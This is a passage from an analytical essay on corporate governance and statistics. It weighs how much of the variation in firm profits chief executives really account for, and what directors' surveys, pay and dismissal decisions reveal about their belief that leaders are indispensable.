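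The 20% is an upper figure for the mismatched firms only, so it is not comparable with the Hungarian 3%, which is an average over all chief executives who were better than their predecessors. It is also inferred from how chief executives use their time and how productive their firms are, not from an experiment that moved executives between firms. But such a gap is plausible, and it would explain how leaders can matter greatly to particular firms while their fixed effects are small.

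A firm may suffer if it loses a chief executive who suits it unusually well, even one whose record elsewhere is ordinary. But if the firm needs a type of leader rather than a particular person, the board can replace its chief executive with anyone else of that type. A mismatched firm loses the 20% by keeping its present chief executive when a better-suited one is available.

Studies of movers are least informative about the leaders whom boards most fear losing. An executive who is valuable for knowing one company's customers, staff and machines has little to offer another employer, and so is unlikely to appear in the data at two firms. Founders who never leave do not count as movers. Bertrand and Schoar found even stronger effects when they included executives who had worked at only one firm for part of the period, but they preferred not to rely on those results, because whatever else happened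 to the company in those years would look like the executive's doing.

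## How much of the variation in profits is assigned to chief executives

Most chief executives run only one listed company, so studies of executives who change firms leave nearly all of them out. Management researchers include the others by dividing up the variation in profits across a large group of companies. Some of that variation follows the economy, the industry or the firm, and some may follow the chief executive. The CEO effect is the share of the variation in firm performance that a statistical model assigns to differences between chief executives. Estimates for American companies range from about 4% to almost 40%, largely because researchers disagree about how to divide the variation.

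### How the division works

Lieberson and O'Connor started this line of research in 1972 with a study of 167 American companies from 1946 to 1965. They assigned 14.5% of the variation in return on sales (profit as a percentage of revenue) to the companies' leaders, according to a table of earlier studies in Hambrick and Quigley's *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (2014).

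1. Collect the return on assets of every firm in every year, and measure how widely the figures spread around their overall average. The measure is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the average.
2. Give each calendar year its own average. The figures now lie a little closer to the averages, and the reduction in variance, as a percentage of the original variance, is the year effect.
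3. Give each industry its own average, and then each firm. The further reductions are the industry effect and the firm effect.
4. Give each chief executive their own average. The further reduction is the CEO effect.
5. Any variation that remains, between different years under the same leader, is unexplained.

R² is the share of the variance that the averages account for, so each effect is the rise in R² at its step.

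Crossland and Hambrick (2007), in *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives*, gave a typical breakdown of the variance in return on assets for 108 American firms. They assigned 3.6% to the year, 11.8% to the industry, 19.1% to the firm and 13.4% to the chief executive, a total of 47.9%. About half of the variance remained unexplained, and later papers give the figure as either 47.9% or 52%. The gap of about four points may be variance that several factors share, because Crossland and Hambrick entered all the factors at once and kept the shared part separate.

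The choice of method makes a large difference. Crossland and Hambrick used another statistical technique on the same firms and got a CEO effect of 30.4%. Hambrick and Quigley think that figure is probably too high, because the technique does not account for each chief executive belonging to a particular firm.

A chief executive's average also includes the work of everybody else who was there at the time. If a new leader brings in a new finance chief, a study that records only the leader will credit the leader with the results of both. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle separately estimated the effects on performance of 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other senior managers at American companies between 2004 and 2017. The other managers' effects were important, but smaller than those of the chief executives.

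### Why the order matters

Suppose Firm J earns 4, 4, 8 and 8 in four successive years, Firm K earns 10, 10, 14 and 14, and each changes its chief executive halfway through. Profit is constant under each of the four leaders, so if a researcher enters the leaders into the analysis first, the CEO effect is 100% and no variance is left for the firms to explain. If the researcher enters the firms first, they account for 69% of the variance and the leaders for only 31%.

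Both calculations are correct, but they differ in how they assign the gap between the two firms. The gap might come from Firm K's brand or from its habit of choosing better leaders. We can't tell which from these figures because no chief executive ran both firms.

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, show how much the estimate depends on the order in which effects are entered. In their data on 1,399 American firms and 3,627 chief executives from 1993 to 2012, the CEO effect was 18.0% when chief executives were entered last and 52.8% when they were entered first. In the usual order, the industry, firm and CEO effects add up to 53.1%, so entering chief executives first assigns them almost all the variation that would otherwise have gone to the firm and the industry.

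Most researchers enter the leaders last because it is the more cautious choice, but Hambrick and Quigley argue that it is too cautious. They imagine a firm that earns 4% for five years, 8% for the next ten under a new chief executive, and 4% for a final five under a third. The firm's average over the twenty years is 6%. The second leader doubled its profitability but appears to have raised it only 2 points above the average, because her own ten years are included in that average.

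They instead compare each leader with the situation they inherited. They replace the firm's long-run average with its profitability in the two years before the leader took over and how highly investors valued it then. They also compare the firm with the rest of its industry in the same year. On data from 315 firms and 830 chief executives, this method gave a CEO effect of 38.5%, compared with 16.3% for the traditional method. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, broadly confirmed the high figure with a much larger sample, though they found a larger firm effect.

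The criticism of long-run averages is fair, but the new method errs in the other direction, by giving leaders too much credit. Two years of profits and a share price describe a company poorly, and the effects of whatever they leave out can be included in the leader's average. If a new chief executive takes over after two unlucky years and the firm recovers, the recovery will count as that person's achievement, as it does in before-and-after comparisons of dismissals.

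Hambrick and Quigley offer two further reasons to trust their figure. First, the traditional method makes Louis Gerstner, whom many people credit with saving IBM, look like a poor chief executive. This argument assumes that Gerstner deserves his reputation. Second, their CEO effect was 42.4% in industries that give chief executives a lot of freedom and 28.3% in industries that give them little. One would expect this difference if the method measured leadership, but companies in the industries that give more freedom may also have more good and bad luck.

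### What a 20% CEO effect means

The CEO effect is a percentage of the variation in profits, but people easily mistake it for a percentage of the profits themselves. In *Do CEOs deserve all the attention they get?*, a University of Georgia press release about his research, Timothy Quigley puts the effect at about 25% and says chief executives "account for a little more than a fourth of a firm's overall profit". In a later paper, Quigley (2021) and his co-authors correctly define the effect as the amount of variance in performance, positive or negative, that differences between chief executives explain once the context is accounted for.

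If three firms earned $99 million, $100 million and $101 million every year, and differed only because of their leaders, the CEO effect would be 100%, yet replacing the best leader with the worst would reduce a firm's profit by only about 2%. If all the leaders were equally good, the CEO effect would be zero, even if the firms would do badly without them.

The misreading can also make leaders seem less important than the estimate implies, because variance is a squared quantity. If leaders account for 20% of the variance in profits, the standard deviation of their effects is the square root of 0.20, or about 45%, of the standard deviation of profits. In Quigley and Graffin's preferred model, chief executives account for 21.8% of the variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points of return on assets. The average firm in their data earned 4.6%. Taken at face value,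 these figures imply that replacing an average chief executive with one who is one standard deviation worse would eliminate about four fifths of an average firm's profit.

That figure seems implausibly large, which is a reason to ask whether it includes things other than leadership. It also doesn't measure how indispensable a chief executive is, because that depends on who could take over. Later in the press release, Quigley warns that a leader's large effect may be a bad one.

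### The rise since 1950

In *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?* (2015), Quigley and Hambrick applied the method to 1,015 American firms in 30 industries between 1950 and 2009. Lieberson and O'Connor, whose data came from before the title of chief executive was common, had counted every new president or chairman as a change of leader, which probably introduced many errors. Quigley and Hambrick instead searched newspapers and company filings to identify the 2,732 people who had really been in charge.

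This is how they divided the variance in return on assets, entering the chief executives last.

| | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 5.4% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Industry | 16.1% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Firm | 47.9% | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Chief executive | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Unexplained | 22.9% | 46.4% | 46.7% |

The CEO effect also rose for return on sales and for the ratio of a firm's market value to its book value, under each of two statistical methods. Across all these estimates, the CEO effect averaged 10% to 12% for successive twenty-year periods that ended before the mid-1980s and around 20% for those that ended after 2000, with a slight decline at the end.

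Profits became much more varied. The standard deviation of return on assets in a typical year rose from 3.7 percentage points in the first period to 11.6 in the last. Differences between leaders would have grown even if their share of the variance had stayed constant, but the share also doubled. As a result, the standard deviation of the leaders' effects on return on assets rose from about 1 percentage point to about 4.6.

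Quigley and Hambrick suggest that pressure from shareholders made executives take bigger risks, markets changed faster, and leaders had more options, such as moving production abroad. They present the rise as an alternative to the view that the public had simply become infatuated with business leaders. They accept that both may be true, since people are also more likely to see the leader as the cause when a firm's results are extreme, whether good or bad.

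Luck could explain part of the rise. The unexplained share of the variance doubled between the first period and the last, as did the CEO effect. Quigley and Hambrick observed each leader for only five or six years on average, too short a time for luck to cancel out, so more luck in yearly profits would have made leaders appear to differ more. But luck cannot explain the whole rise, at least if it is independent from year to year, because the CEO effect rose by nearly 5 points from the second period to the last while the unexplained share hardly changed.

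### Random numbers with a CEO effect

Markus Fitza, a management professor at Texas A&M University, argued in 2014 that most of the CEO effect could be chance. According to Carrier Management (2015), he found a CEO effect of 17.7% when he applied the traditional method to the results of the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012. He then kept the same firms, years and leaders but replaced every profit figure with a random number drawn from a bell curve with the same average and spread. CEOs could not have influenced these random numbers, but the method still produced an average CEO effect of 13.3% over 100 trials.

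The reason is that, as in the studies of executives who change firms, luck does not cancel out over a few years. Each additional average that a researcher introduces fits a little of the noise, and in purely random data the total is easy to predict:

CEO effect from noise alone ≈ (number of leaders − number of firms) ÷ number of firm-years.

In Quigley and Graffin's data this is (3,627 − 1,399) ÷ 20,348, or 10.9%. When they repeated Fitza's experiment, they got 11.0%. Their figure is lower than his mainly because they left out leaders with only one year in the data. A single year is its own average, so the method fits it perfectly.

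Fitza subtracted 13.8%, the upper end of the margin of error for the random data, from the 17.7% found in the real data. He concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation in performance was a CEO effect clearly distinguishable from chance.

Quigley and Graffin replied that he had used the wrong measure. R² can never fall when a researcher adds more averages, even useless ones. Adjusted R² includes a penalty for each:

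adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) ÷ (n − p − 1),

where n is the number of firm-years and p is the number of averages beyond the overall one. Measured this way, the chief executives added 13.0% in the real data and 0.0% in the random data.

They also used a multilevel model, which assumes that leaders' effects follow a bell curve. It estimates how wide that curve must be to account for the differences between leaders' averages, after allowing for how much profits vary from year to year under the same leader. This gave a CEO effect of 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

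Quigley and Graffin are right on this point, and simple arithmetic shows why without either technique. Fitza subtracted the full effect of luck found in random data, where all of the variation is luck. In the real data, only about 54% of the variation is unexplained after the adjustment, so luck of this kind should add only about 54% of 11 points, or 6 points, to the CEO effect. That leaves roughly 12 of the 18.0 points, much closer to Quigley and Graffin's 13.0% than to Fitza's 3.9%.

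### Luck that lasts

Fitza's random numbers were independent of one another, but companies' good and bad years come in runs. A lawsuit or a successful product can affect a company's profits for most of a chief executive's time in office. Quigley and Graffin mention Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches as head of General Motors that resulted from decisions made years earlier.

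If half of each year's luck carries over to the next, the averages of leaders who serve five years will have more than twice the variance they would have if each year's luck were independent. Adjusted R² and multilevel models like Quigley and Graffin's don't allow for this. They compare leaders' averages with the variation between single years and assign the excess to the leaders.

Quigley and Graffin concede that they did not solve this problem, but suggest that it should largely cancel out over many leaders. Luck can make an ordinary chief executive look exceptional, they say, and it can also make an exceptional one look ordinary. Both things happen, but they do not cancel in a variance. If leaders' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and lasting luck, unrelated to ability, also has a standard deviation of 2, then

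variance of leaders' averages = 2² + 2² = 8,

which is twice the variance of the true effects. Luck would reduce the spread only if it tended to favour bad leaders and hurt good ones.

Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that, under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from chance, whichever statistical method is used. The strength of this answer depends on how long luck lasts. If a researcher assumes that luck typically lasts about as long as a chief executive's tenure, no method based on averages can separate it from the CEO effect. But Fitza was right that the replies to his first paper had dealt only with luck that changes every year. The estimates of 13.0% and 21.8% therefore include an unknown amount of lasting luck. They may also leave out part of the real CEO effect, since some of what a long-serving chief executive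 achieves is counted in the firm's average.

### Shuffling the leaders

Berry and Fowler allow for lasting luck without assuming how long it lasts. They keep each firm's results in their true order and shuffle the order in which its leaders served, without changing how long each leader served. For example, if a firm earned 4, 4 and 10 in three years, with one leader in charge for the first two and another for the third, the shuffle could assign the first year to the second leader and the next two to the first.

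| | Leaders' averages | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True order: two years, then one | 4 and 10 | 1 |
| Reversed order: one year, then two | 4 and 7 | 0.25 |

The overall average is 6, so the squared distances from it are 4, 4 and 16, which add up to 24. In the true order, each year's figure equals its leader's average, so R² is 1. In the reversed order, the years that earned 4 and 10 belong to the same leader, whose average is 7. The squared distances from the leaders' averages are then 0, 9 and 9, which add up to 18, so R² is 1 − 18/24, or 0.25.

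The profits jumped exactly when the leader changed, which is what one would expect if the leaders differed. In a single firm it could easily be a coincidence, since there are only two possible orders and one of them has to fit better. But if the true order fits better than shuffled ones across hundreds of firms, coincidence becomes unlikely. Berry and Fowler repeat the shuffle many times and count how often a shuffled order gives a higher R² than the true one. That proportion is the p-value. A run of good years raises R² in the shuffled data as much as in the real data, so it does not look like leadership. (Where two leaders served equally long, swapping them changes nothing, and that firm adds no information.)

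Berry and Fowler's results for American mayors show why the shuffle is necessary. The mayors' true terms accounted for 61% of the variation in changes in city employment (R²), but so did the shuffled terms. Adjusted R², which is meant to remove the effect of adding useless averages, was still 53% for the shuffled terms.

Berry and Fowler applied the test to politicians, chief executives and sports coaches. These are some of their results.

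| Leaders | Outcome | R², true order | Average R², shuffled | P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executives | Return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 0.41 |
| Chief executives | Cash holdings | 16.9% | 14.8% | 0.03 |
| National leaders | Economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.003 |
| American state governors | Property crime | 18.2% | 16.6% | 0.04 |
| American mayors | Employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 0.43 |
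| Professional football coaches | Games won | 35.0% | 31.8% | 0.015 |
| Professional basketball coaches | Games won | 41.5% | 31.5% | below 0.001 |

The chief executives led nearly 600 large American firms between 1970 and 2015. Of nine outcomes, including investment, debt, cash flow and two measures of profitability, only cash holdings differed significantly between leaders. Overheads were close to significant, with a p-value of 0.06. The result for cash holdings may be due to chance, since nine independent tests with no real effects would have a 37% probability of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

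National leaders appear to account for about 24% of the variation in economic growth within countries, though Berry and Fowler found no sign of an effect in countries that had always been democracies. Coaches in American football, basketball, baseball and ice hockey account for roughly 20% to 30% of the variation in games won. These results show that the test can detect differences between leaders in some settings, which matters when interpreting the other results.

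### How much could the test have missed?

A test can fail to detect an effect because there is none or because there are too few data. To see how large an effect their test could detect, Berry and Fowler ran it on artificial results with leader effects of known size. It usually missed effects that made up 5% of the variation, detected effects of 15% reliably in most settings, and detected effects of 25% almost always. They had more statistical power for chief executives than for national leaders, and they did find an effect for national leaders.

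So if chief executives accounted for 20% of the variation in what Berry and Fowler measured, the test would probably have detected it. A much smaller effect could easily have gone undetected, and it might still matter to the owners. In Quigley and Graffin's data, an effect that accounted for 5% of the variation within firms would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points of return on assets, about a third of the average firm's return. The test is therefore compatible with the evidence from sudden deaths that some firms do noticeably better or worse under a different leader.

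The artificial results also contained only independent yearly luck, so the test may be less powerful with real profits, where luck lasts.

A more serious limitation is that Berry and Fowler measured every outcome as a proportional change from the year before. They reasoned that a good leader would keep improving results rather than raise them once. That makes sense for economic growth, but it is less clearly true of profitability. Suppose a new chief executive raises a firm's return on assets from 8% to 11% in her first year and keeps it there for ten years. The proportional change is 38% in the first year and zero in the other nine, so those nine years look no different from her predecessor's. The traditional method, which uses the level of profits, would assign her a large effect. Proportional changes are also erratic when profits are close to zero. The null result is therefore strong evidence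 that chief executives don't differ greatly in how fast they improve profits from year to year, but weaker evidence about the level at which they keep them.

Even where leaders clearly differ, it takes a long time to tell which are good. Berry and Fowler simulated professional football leagues in which all coaches were equally able. In 62% of these leagues, at least one coach had a first season as good as the best first season in the history of the real league. Using only a coach's first four seasons, they could not show that any coach had ever been better than average. After 17 seasons, Bill Belichick of the New England Patriots clearly stood out, since only 5 of 10,000 simulated leagues produced a coach with such a record. A board has far less evidence about a chief executive, who produces one set of accounts a year and seldom stays for 17 years.

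### Can the leader's name improve a forecast?

A model with thousands of averages can fit past profits well and still be useless for predicting new ones. In *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the CEO effect as the gain in predictive accuracy when a model has information about both the firm and its chief executive, rather than the firm alone. They trained the model on some of the data and tested it on data it had not used, a procedure known as out-of-sample testing. An average that fits a leader's past luck will not improve these predictions unless the luck continues.

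Using data on 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years, Shimao and colleagues found that knowing who the chief executive was did not substantially improve predictions of profits in data the model had not seen. Their main model used gradient boosting, which builds a long series of simple decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They got similar results with close to 100 alternative models, so a poor choice of model is unlikely to explain the finding. They conclude that the CEO effects in earlier research depend on testing a model with the same data used to fit it.

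The result indicates that a leader's record is of little use for forecasting profits, but it is less decisive about whether leaders matter. The data included an average of only 1.4 chief executives per firm, so most firms must have had only one. At those firms, identifying the firm also identifies its leader, so adding the leader's identity to a model cannot improve its forecasts, even if profits depended entirely on that person. A new chief executive also has no record on which to base a forecast. And if leaders succeed at some firms and fail at others, as the research on fit suggests, a model would need to account for what kind of firm suits each of them.

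*Contextualized CEO Effect*, a paper listed by the China Europe International Business School, argues that the CEO effect exists but is hidden in written information that ordinary data leave out. The researchers converted chief executives' biographies and descriptions of the firms' circumstances into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. They then trained neural networks to predict performance from these embeddings. Including the text raised out-of-sample R² by 3.54 percentage points, even after they controlled for standard measures of a leader's ability. The gain was larger when the economy was uncertain and in heavily regulated industries.

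A gain of 3.54 points is well below the CEO effects of 13% to 22% that Quigley and Graffin found, though the two are not directly comparable. Part of the gain could also reflect the firm rather than its leadership, because the text describes both the firm and the person. Even a biography may contain information about the firm, because boards choose different people for different situations. If struggling companies tend to hire executives with restructuring experience, a model can learn to predict low profits from such a biography, whether or not those executives help.

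## What directors and observers believe, and how boards act on it

Researchers disagree about the CEO effect, so a board deciding whether to keep its chief executive has to act on what its members think the company would lose. In the summer of 2017, Stanford researchers surveyed 113 directors of Fortune 250 companies (the 250 American companies with the highest revenue) and 18 recruiters and pay consultants who advise such companies. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that, on average, the directors thought fewer than four people could run their company at least as well as its present chief executive.

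### How many people could do the job

Nicholas Donatiello, David Larcker and Brian Tayan, who worked on the survey, give its wording in *Are CEOs a Dime a Dozen or Worth Their Weight in Gold?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They asked directors roughly how many people, inside or outside the company, could immediately take over as chief executive and perform at least as well as the current leader. They also asked about other companies, and Snyder (2017) reported the directors' answers about some well-known leaders.

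| Post | Number of capable people |
| --- | --- |
| Chief executive of the director's own company | Fewer than 4 |
| Chief executive of its biggest competitor | 6 |
| Leader of a turnaround at a large company in the same industry | 9 |
| Jeff Bezos's post at Amazon | 2 |
| Warren Buffett's at Berkshire Hathaway, or Elon Musk's at Tesla | 3 |
| Mary Barra's at General Motors, or Ian Read's at Pfizer | 14 |
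| David Taylor's at Procter & Gamble, or Virginia Rometty's at IBM | 15 |

Taken literally, the first answer doesn't mean that directors consider their chief executive indispensable. If three other people would do at least as well, and one of them would take the job for acceptable pay, the company would lose only the cost of replacing the chief executive. Directors who fear a larger loss must doubt that they could recognise or attract one of those people. Tayan describes the difficulty of recognising them when he says that a board can be unsure whether a candidate has what it takes, even if the candidate meets all the criteria.

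The count also doesn't measure how much worse the next candidates would be. A director would answer "three" whether hundreds of other people were almost as good or everyone else would ruin the company.

The directors thought their own leader was harder to match than the leaders of other companies. Large companies are often one another's biggest competitors, so if directors judged all leaders by the same standard, the first two figures in the table should be about equal. The gap may mean that directors overrate the person they chose. But they also know more about what their own company needs, and a few high answers may account for much of the difference. Snyder reports that 68% of directors thought fewer than five people could run the competitor, although the average answer was six.

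The difference between founders and professional managers was larger than the researchers had expected. Amazon replaced Bezos in 2021, but one planned handover can't show whether the directors were right, because nobody knows how the company would have done if he had stayed.

The recruiters and consultants were modestly more optimistic than the directors about the supply of candidates. They probably know more candidates than directors do, but recruiters also earn fees from searches, which gives them a reason to think a search will succeed.

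Some boards may not have looked for candidates. Hunt Scanlon's *Pay for Performance* (2016) describes a 2015 survey by the consulting firm AlixPartners and the search firm Vardis, in which 31% of respondents said that their company had identified no successor and another 20% that it had identified only one. Public companies were better prepared, but 18% of them had identified none. A board that knows of so few candidates could easily assume that there are no others. Real shortages exist, as the losses in Italy's thin labour markets show, but a Fortune 250 company can recruit from much further away than a chemical firm in Prato.

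Believing in a shortage of capable candidates can change how a board behaves, whether or not the shortage is real. Donatiello and colleagues warn that directors who think such candidates are extremely scarce may tolerate performance and conduct they would otherwise not accept, because assessing the leader critically would oblige them to risk a search.

### Credit for 40% of performance

A better-known figure comes from an earlier survey of 107 chief executives and directors of Fortune 500 companies by Stanford's Rock Center for Corporate Governance and the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles. Directors credited the chief executive with 40% of a company's performance, while chief executives credited themselves with 30% (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2016). Stanford paraphrases the question as how much of a company's performance is "directly attributable to the efforts of the CEO".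 Respondents could take "performance" to mean this year's profit, the change since last year or the lead over competitors, and the paraphrase doesn't mention another leader to compare the current one with.

The respondents also estimated the contribution of the whole senior management team, including the chief executive. Directors credited the team with 73% of performance, and chief executives credited it with 50%. Directors therefore gave the chief executive about 55% of the team's credit, and chief executives gave about 60%. The directors differ more in their high opinion of management in general than in any special regard for the chief executive.

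In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *CEO Pay, Performance, and Value Sharing* (2016), Donatiello, Larcker and Tayan compare the directors' 40% with two research estimates, 3.9% from a 1988 study and 29.2% from a 2005 one. They conclude that directors take a more favourable view than even the higher estimate supports. But the figures aren't comparable, because the research estimates are shares of the variation in results between companies, while the directors estimated a share of the results themselves. For the same reason, Hambrick and Quigley's estimate of 38.5% doesn't confirm the directors' answer, although the two numbers are close.

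Giving someone credit for a result also doesn't imply that nobody else could have achieved it. A passenger may credit the pilot with a safe landing while knowing that thousands of other pilots would have managed it. Another of the directors' answers suggests that they may think about chief executives in much the same way. When the researchers asked how much a chief executive should receive if the company's value rose by $100 million in a year, the typical director thought $2 million was fair. A director who attributes 40% of that rise to the chief executive credits them with $40 million. The two answers are consistent if the director believes that other capable people would also have produced most of the $40 million and would have accepted ordinary pay for it.

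The 40% figure is therefore better evidence that directors think the job is important than that they think the person in it is irreplaceable. It doesn't measure how indispensable chief executives are or how indispensable directors believe them to be, so it can't show that directors overestimate their indispensability.

### The romance of leadership

In 1985 Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich coined the term "romance of leadership" for the tendency to treat leaders as the main cause of whatever happens to an organisation. They wanted to explain why people remained so committed to the idea of leadership even after Lieberson and O'Connor had raised doubts about how much leaders affect profits.

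Their work included three experiments, which Bligh and Schyns summarise in *The Romance Lives On*. Participants learned about an outcome at an organisation and judged what had caused it. The possible causes included the leader, the subordinates and outside events, all equally likely. When the outcome was extremely good or bad, participants were more likely to attribute it to the leader than to the other causes, and this tendency grew with the size of the outcome.

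More extreme results justify a larger estimate of a leader's contribution, but not necessarily a larger share of the credit. Suppose that leaders account for a fifth of the variance in results and that both their effects and those of everything else follow a bell curve. If a company beats its usual return by 1 point, the best estimate of the leader's contribution is 0.2 points. If it beats it by 10 points, the best estimate is 2 points, which is still a fifth of the total. The participants' tendency to give leaders a greater share of the credit for extreme results makes sense only if leaders are especially likely to cause such results, for instance by staking the company on one product.

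This tendency could make a board overestimate its leader after very good years or too eager to dismiss one after very bad years. Bligh and Schyns describe an experiment by Gibson and Schroeder (2003) in which observers blamed senior managers more than junior employees for failures, but gave them no more credit for successes. People who romanticise leadership in general may therefore still think that a particular leader should be dismissed.

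A follow-up to the 1985 experiments has failed to replicate. In 1987 Meindl and Ehrlich gave 111 business students a fact sheet about a company's sales, profits and share price. Depending on the group, the sheet attributed the company's performance to its leadership, its employees, changes in the market or changes in regulation. Students who read that leadership was responsible rated the company as more profitable and less risky. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues, in *The Romance of Leadership*, ran two replications as close to the original as they could, planning for at least 400 students in the first, and two more with older, more experienced participants and some new conditions. The four studies did not support the original finding, so people apparently don't value a company more highly just because someone attributes its success to a leader. The replications don't challenge the 1985 result,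 because they tested how people rate companies, not whom they credit.

Belief in leaders can also affect decisions. In *Romance of leadership and management decision making*, Felfe and Petersen asked 145 clerical workers to approve or reject projects in a simulation, and varied how likely the leader and the circumstances were to make each project succeed. According to Hammond and colleagues, participants who scored high on a scale of romanticism about leaders gave more weight to the leader, and favoured projects with a promising leader even when the circumstances were poor. In a later experiment by Herrmann and Felfe, this still happened when participants knew that success did not depend on the leader.

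None of these participants had to run a company, and directors see much more of their chief executive than the participants saw of an imaginary one. Bligh and Schyns suggest that people who work closely with a leader may judge the leader more realistically because they see the leader's constraints. Bligh and Schyns knew of no test of this idea.

In *Searching for a Corporate Savior* (2002), Rakesh Khurana argues that directors of troubled companies look for a charismatic outsider to rescue the business, and consider only people who already have the status and reputation that investors and the press expect. In his view this keeps the market for chief executives artificially small, because many capable people are never considered. This could also explain why directors in the 2017 survey thought the supply of talent was tiny. Donatiello similarly says that pressure to choose well makes directors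 risk averse and narrows their view of who might be acceptable. If they are right, a company may have few successors its board would accept, even though many people could do the job.

### What pay can tell us

Boards also reveal something of their beliefs by what they pay. Very high pay looks like evidence that directors consider their leader almost irreplaceable, but Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier showed in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008) that it need not be. In their model, firms compete for executives who differ slightly in talent, and talent is worth more in a larger firm because it affects more money. The value of hiring the better of two executives is

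extra value = difference in talent × size of the firm.

Suppose one executive would raise a firm's value by 0.02% more than the next best. The difference is worth $20,000 to a firm worth $100 million and $20 million to one worth $100 billion. The larger firm could sensibly pay millions more for the better executive, even though hiring the other would leave it only about 0.02% less valuable. Big Think's *Are CEOs Underpaid?* likewise argues that the head of a big corporation need only be a little better than a potential replacement to be worth a lot more money.

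The argument shows that high pay is compatible with tiny differences in talent. It doesn't show that the differences are tiny or that boards set pay well, because the model's estimates of talent are based on pay and assume that firms compete efficiently. Share price movements of several per cent after sudden deaths suggest that the gaps between a leader and the next one are often much larger, at least in smaller companies. Snyder reports that Tayan doesn't claim high pay is efficient, only that directors who see few candidates won't let $1 million stop them from hiring one.

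In *What death can tell*, Nguyen and Nielsen (2014) compared top executives' pay with an outside measure of their value, the share price reaction to their sudden deaths. As they explain in HKUST (2017), this reaction should equal the executive's expected contribution after pay, compared with that of the expected replacement. Executives whose deaths were followed by worse share price reactions had generally earned more. The link was stronger for professional executives and for those with high pay.

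So boards pay more to the people whom investors value more, which makes it less likely that pay reflects only friendship or power. But pay and share prices both depend on opinions. If investors and directors admire the same famous executives for the same bad reasons, the two measures will match even though both are wrong. The best evidence against this is that investors' reactions to an executive's death predicted later profits.

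In *What Death Can Tell* (2014), the published version of their study, Nguyen and Nielsen also estimate how the gains from a good match are divided. The average chief executive appears to keep 65% of the marginal rent, the extra value created by the firm employing that executive, and shareholders get the other 35%. If that value is 100, shareholders lose about 35, plus the cost of the transition, when the executive leaves. They no longer pay the executive the other 65, so a board that expects them to lose the whole 100 overstates their loss. The 65% may be too high, since pay changed very little relative to firm value in the 48 deaths for which Jenter and colleagues could compare the executive's pay with the successor's.

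CFO, a magazine for finance executives, gave a simpler but less convincing reading of the same data. It reported that shares rose after 42% of the deaths, and took a rise to mean that the executive had been overpaid. But shares rise on many ordinary days, so roughly half of the executives would have seemed overpaid by this test even if their deaths had made no difference. A rise can also mean that the firm had the wrong leader at a reasonable salary.

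### Tesla's vote

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could give Elon Musk shares worth about $1 trillion if the company met very ambitious targets. The board had urged them to approve it, and its chair, Robyn Denholm, had warned that Musk might otherwise leave. Directors rarely argue so openly that a chief executive is indispensable.

The vote shows that the argument persuaded enough shareholders, or at least didn't put them off. It can't show what Tesla would lose without Musk, because no one observed Tesla without him. Shareholders didn't have to believe he was irreplaceable to vote for the plan. Most of the award depends on gains so large that many of them may have thought it a low price for success and expected to lose little if he failed. A board that wants approval for a pay plan also has good reason to stress how much the company needs the person who will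 receive it, whether or not its members privately think the loss would be that large.

A steep fall in Tesla's share price after Musk's departure would show what investors had expected of him, but it wouldn't settle whether he was indispensable, because they could have been wrong about him or his successor. The directors surveyed in 2017 thought three people could replace him, but that was eight years before the vote, and most of them presumably knew Tesla only from outside.

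### A cost of $200 million that is mostly not a cost

The clearest evidence that boards are too reluctant to dismiss chief executives is how rarely they do it. By Taylor's estimate, they act as if a replacement cost shareholders at least $200 million, most of which is not a real cost to shareholders.

Suppose a board expects a new leader to make the firm $150 million more valuable, and severance and the search would cost $40 million. Shareholders would gain $110 million from the change. If boards in this position usually keep the old leader, they must be treating other considerations as worth at least $110 million.

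Taylor predicts that shareholder value would rise by 3% if boards stopped perceiving this extra cost and nothing else changed. Jenter and colleagues found a similar average rise in share price, 4.4%, when chief executives over 65 died suddenly. The figures measure different things, since the 3% is a prediction about firms in general and the 4.4% comes from 24 deaths in an unusual group. But these two very different methods both suggest that some boards keep leaders when replacing them would benefit shareholders.

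Neither method shows why. Taylor attributes the extra cost to entrenchment, including directors' personal ties to the leader, but an honest mistake would look the same in his data. Let G be the real gain to shareholders from a better leader, before any costs, and c the real cost of the change. Let p be the personal cost to directors of dismissing someone, expressed in dollars, and m the amount by which they overrate their present leader. The board sees a gain of only G − m, so it dismisses the leader if G − m is greater than c + p, or

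G > c + p + m.

An economist can at best estimate the sum on the right from boards' decisions. Subtracting an estimate of c leaves p + m, and the decisions don't show how much of that is reluctance (p) and how much is error (m). Taylor's model assumes that boards learn about ability without systematic error, so it sets m to zero and attributes the whole remainder to p. If directors tend to overrate their chief executives, part of what he calls entrenchment is perceived indispensability.

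### What directors know that the statistics miss

Directors could fairly object that nobody has measured what their own company would lose. The studies describe groups of firms, and even the best-fitting model of share price reactions to deaths leaves most of the variation between leaders unexplained. A director may know that the chief executive personally won the largest customer, that two division heads would leave with them, or that the only good outside candidate has just declined. Data on ages and tenures don't include such facts. Investors could tell quite well which firms would do worse after a death, and directors normally have better information than investors.

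This is a strong reason to listen to directors about which companies depend most on their leader, but a weaker reason to accept their estimates of how much a company would lose without that leader. Those estimates require comparing the present leader with possible successors, whom directors know far less well. Much of what directors know about the company also comes from the chief executive. Profits don't help them much, since Lyman's estimates imply that a board remains quite uncertain about a leader's ability even after 15 years.

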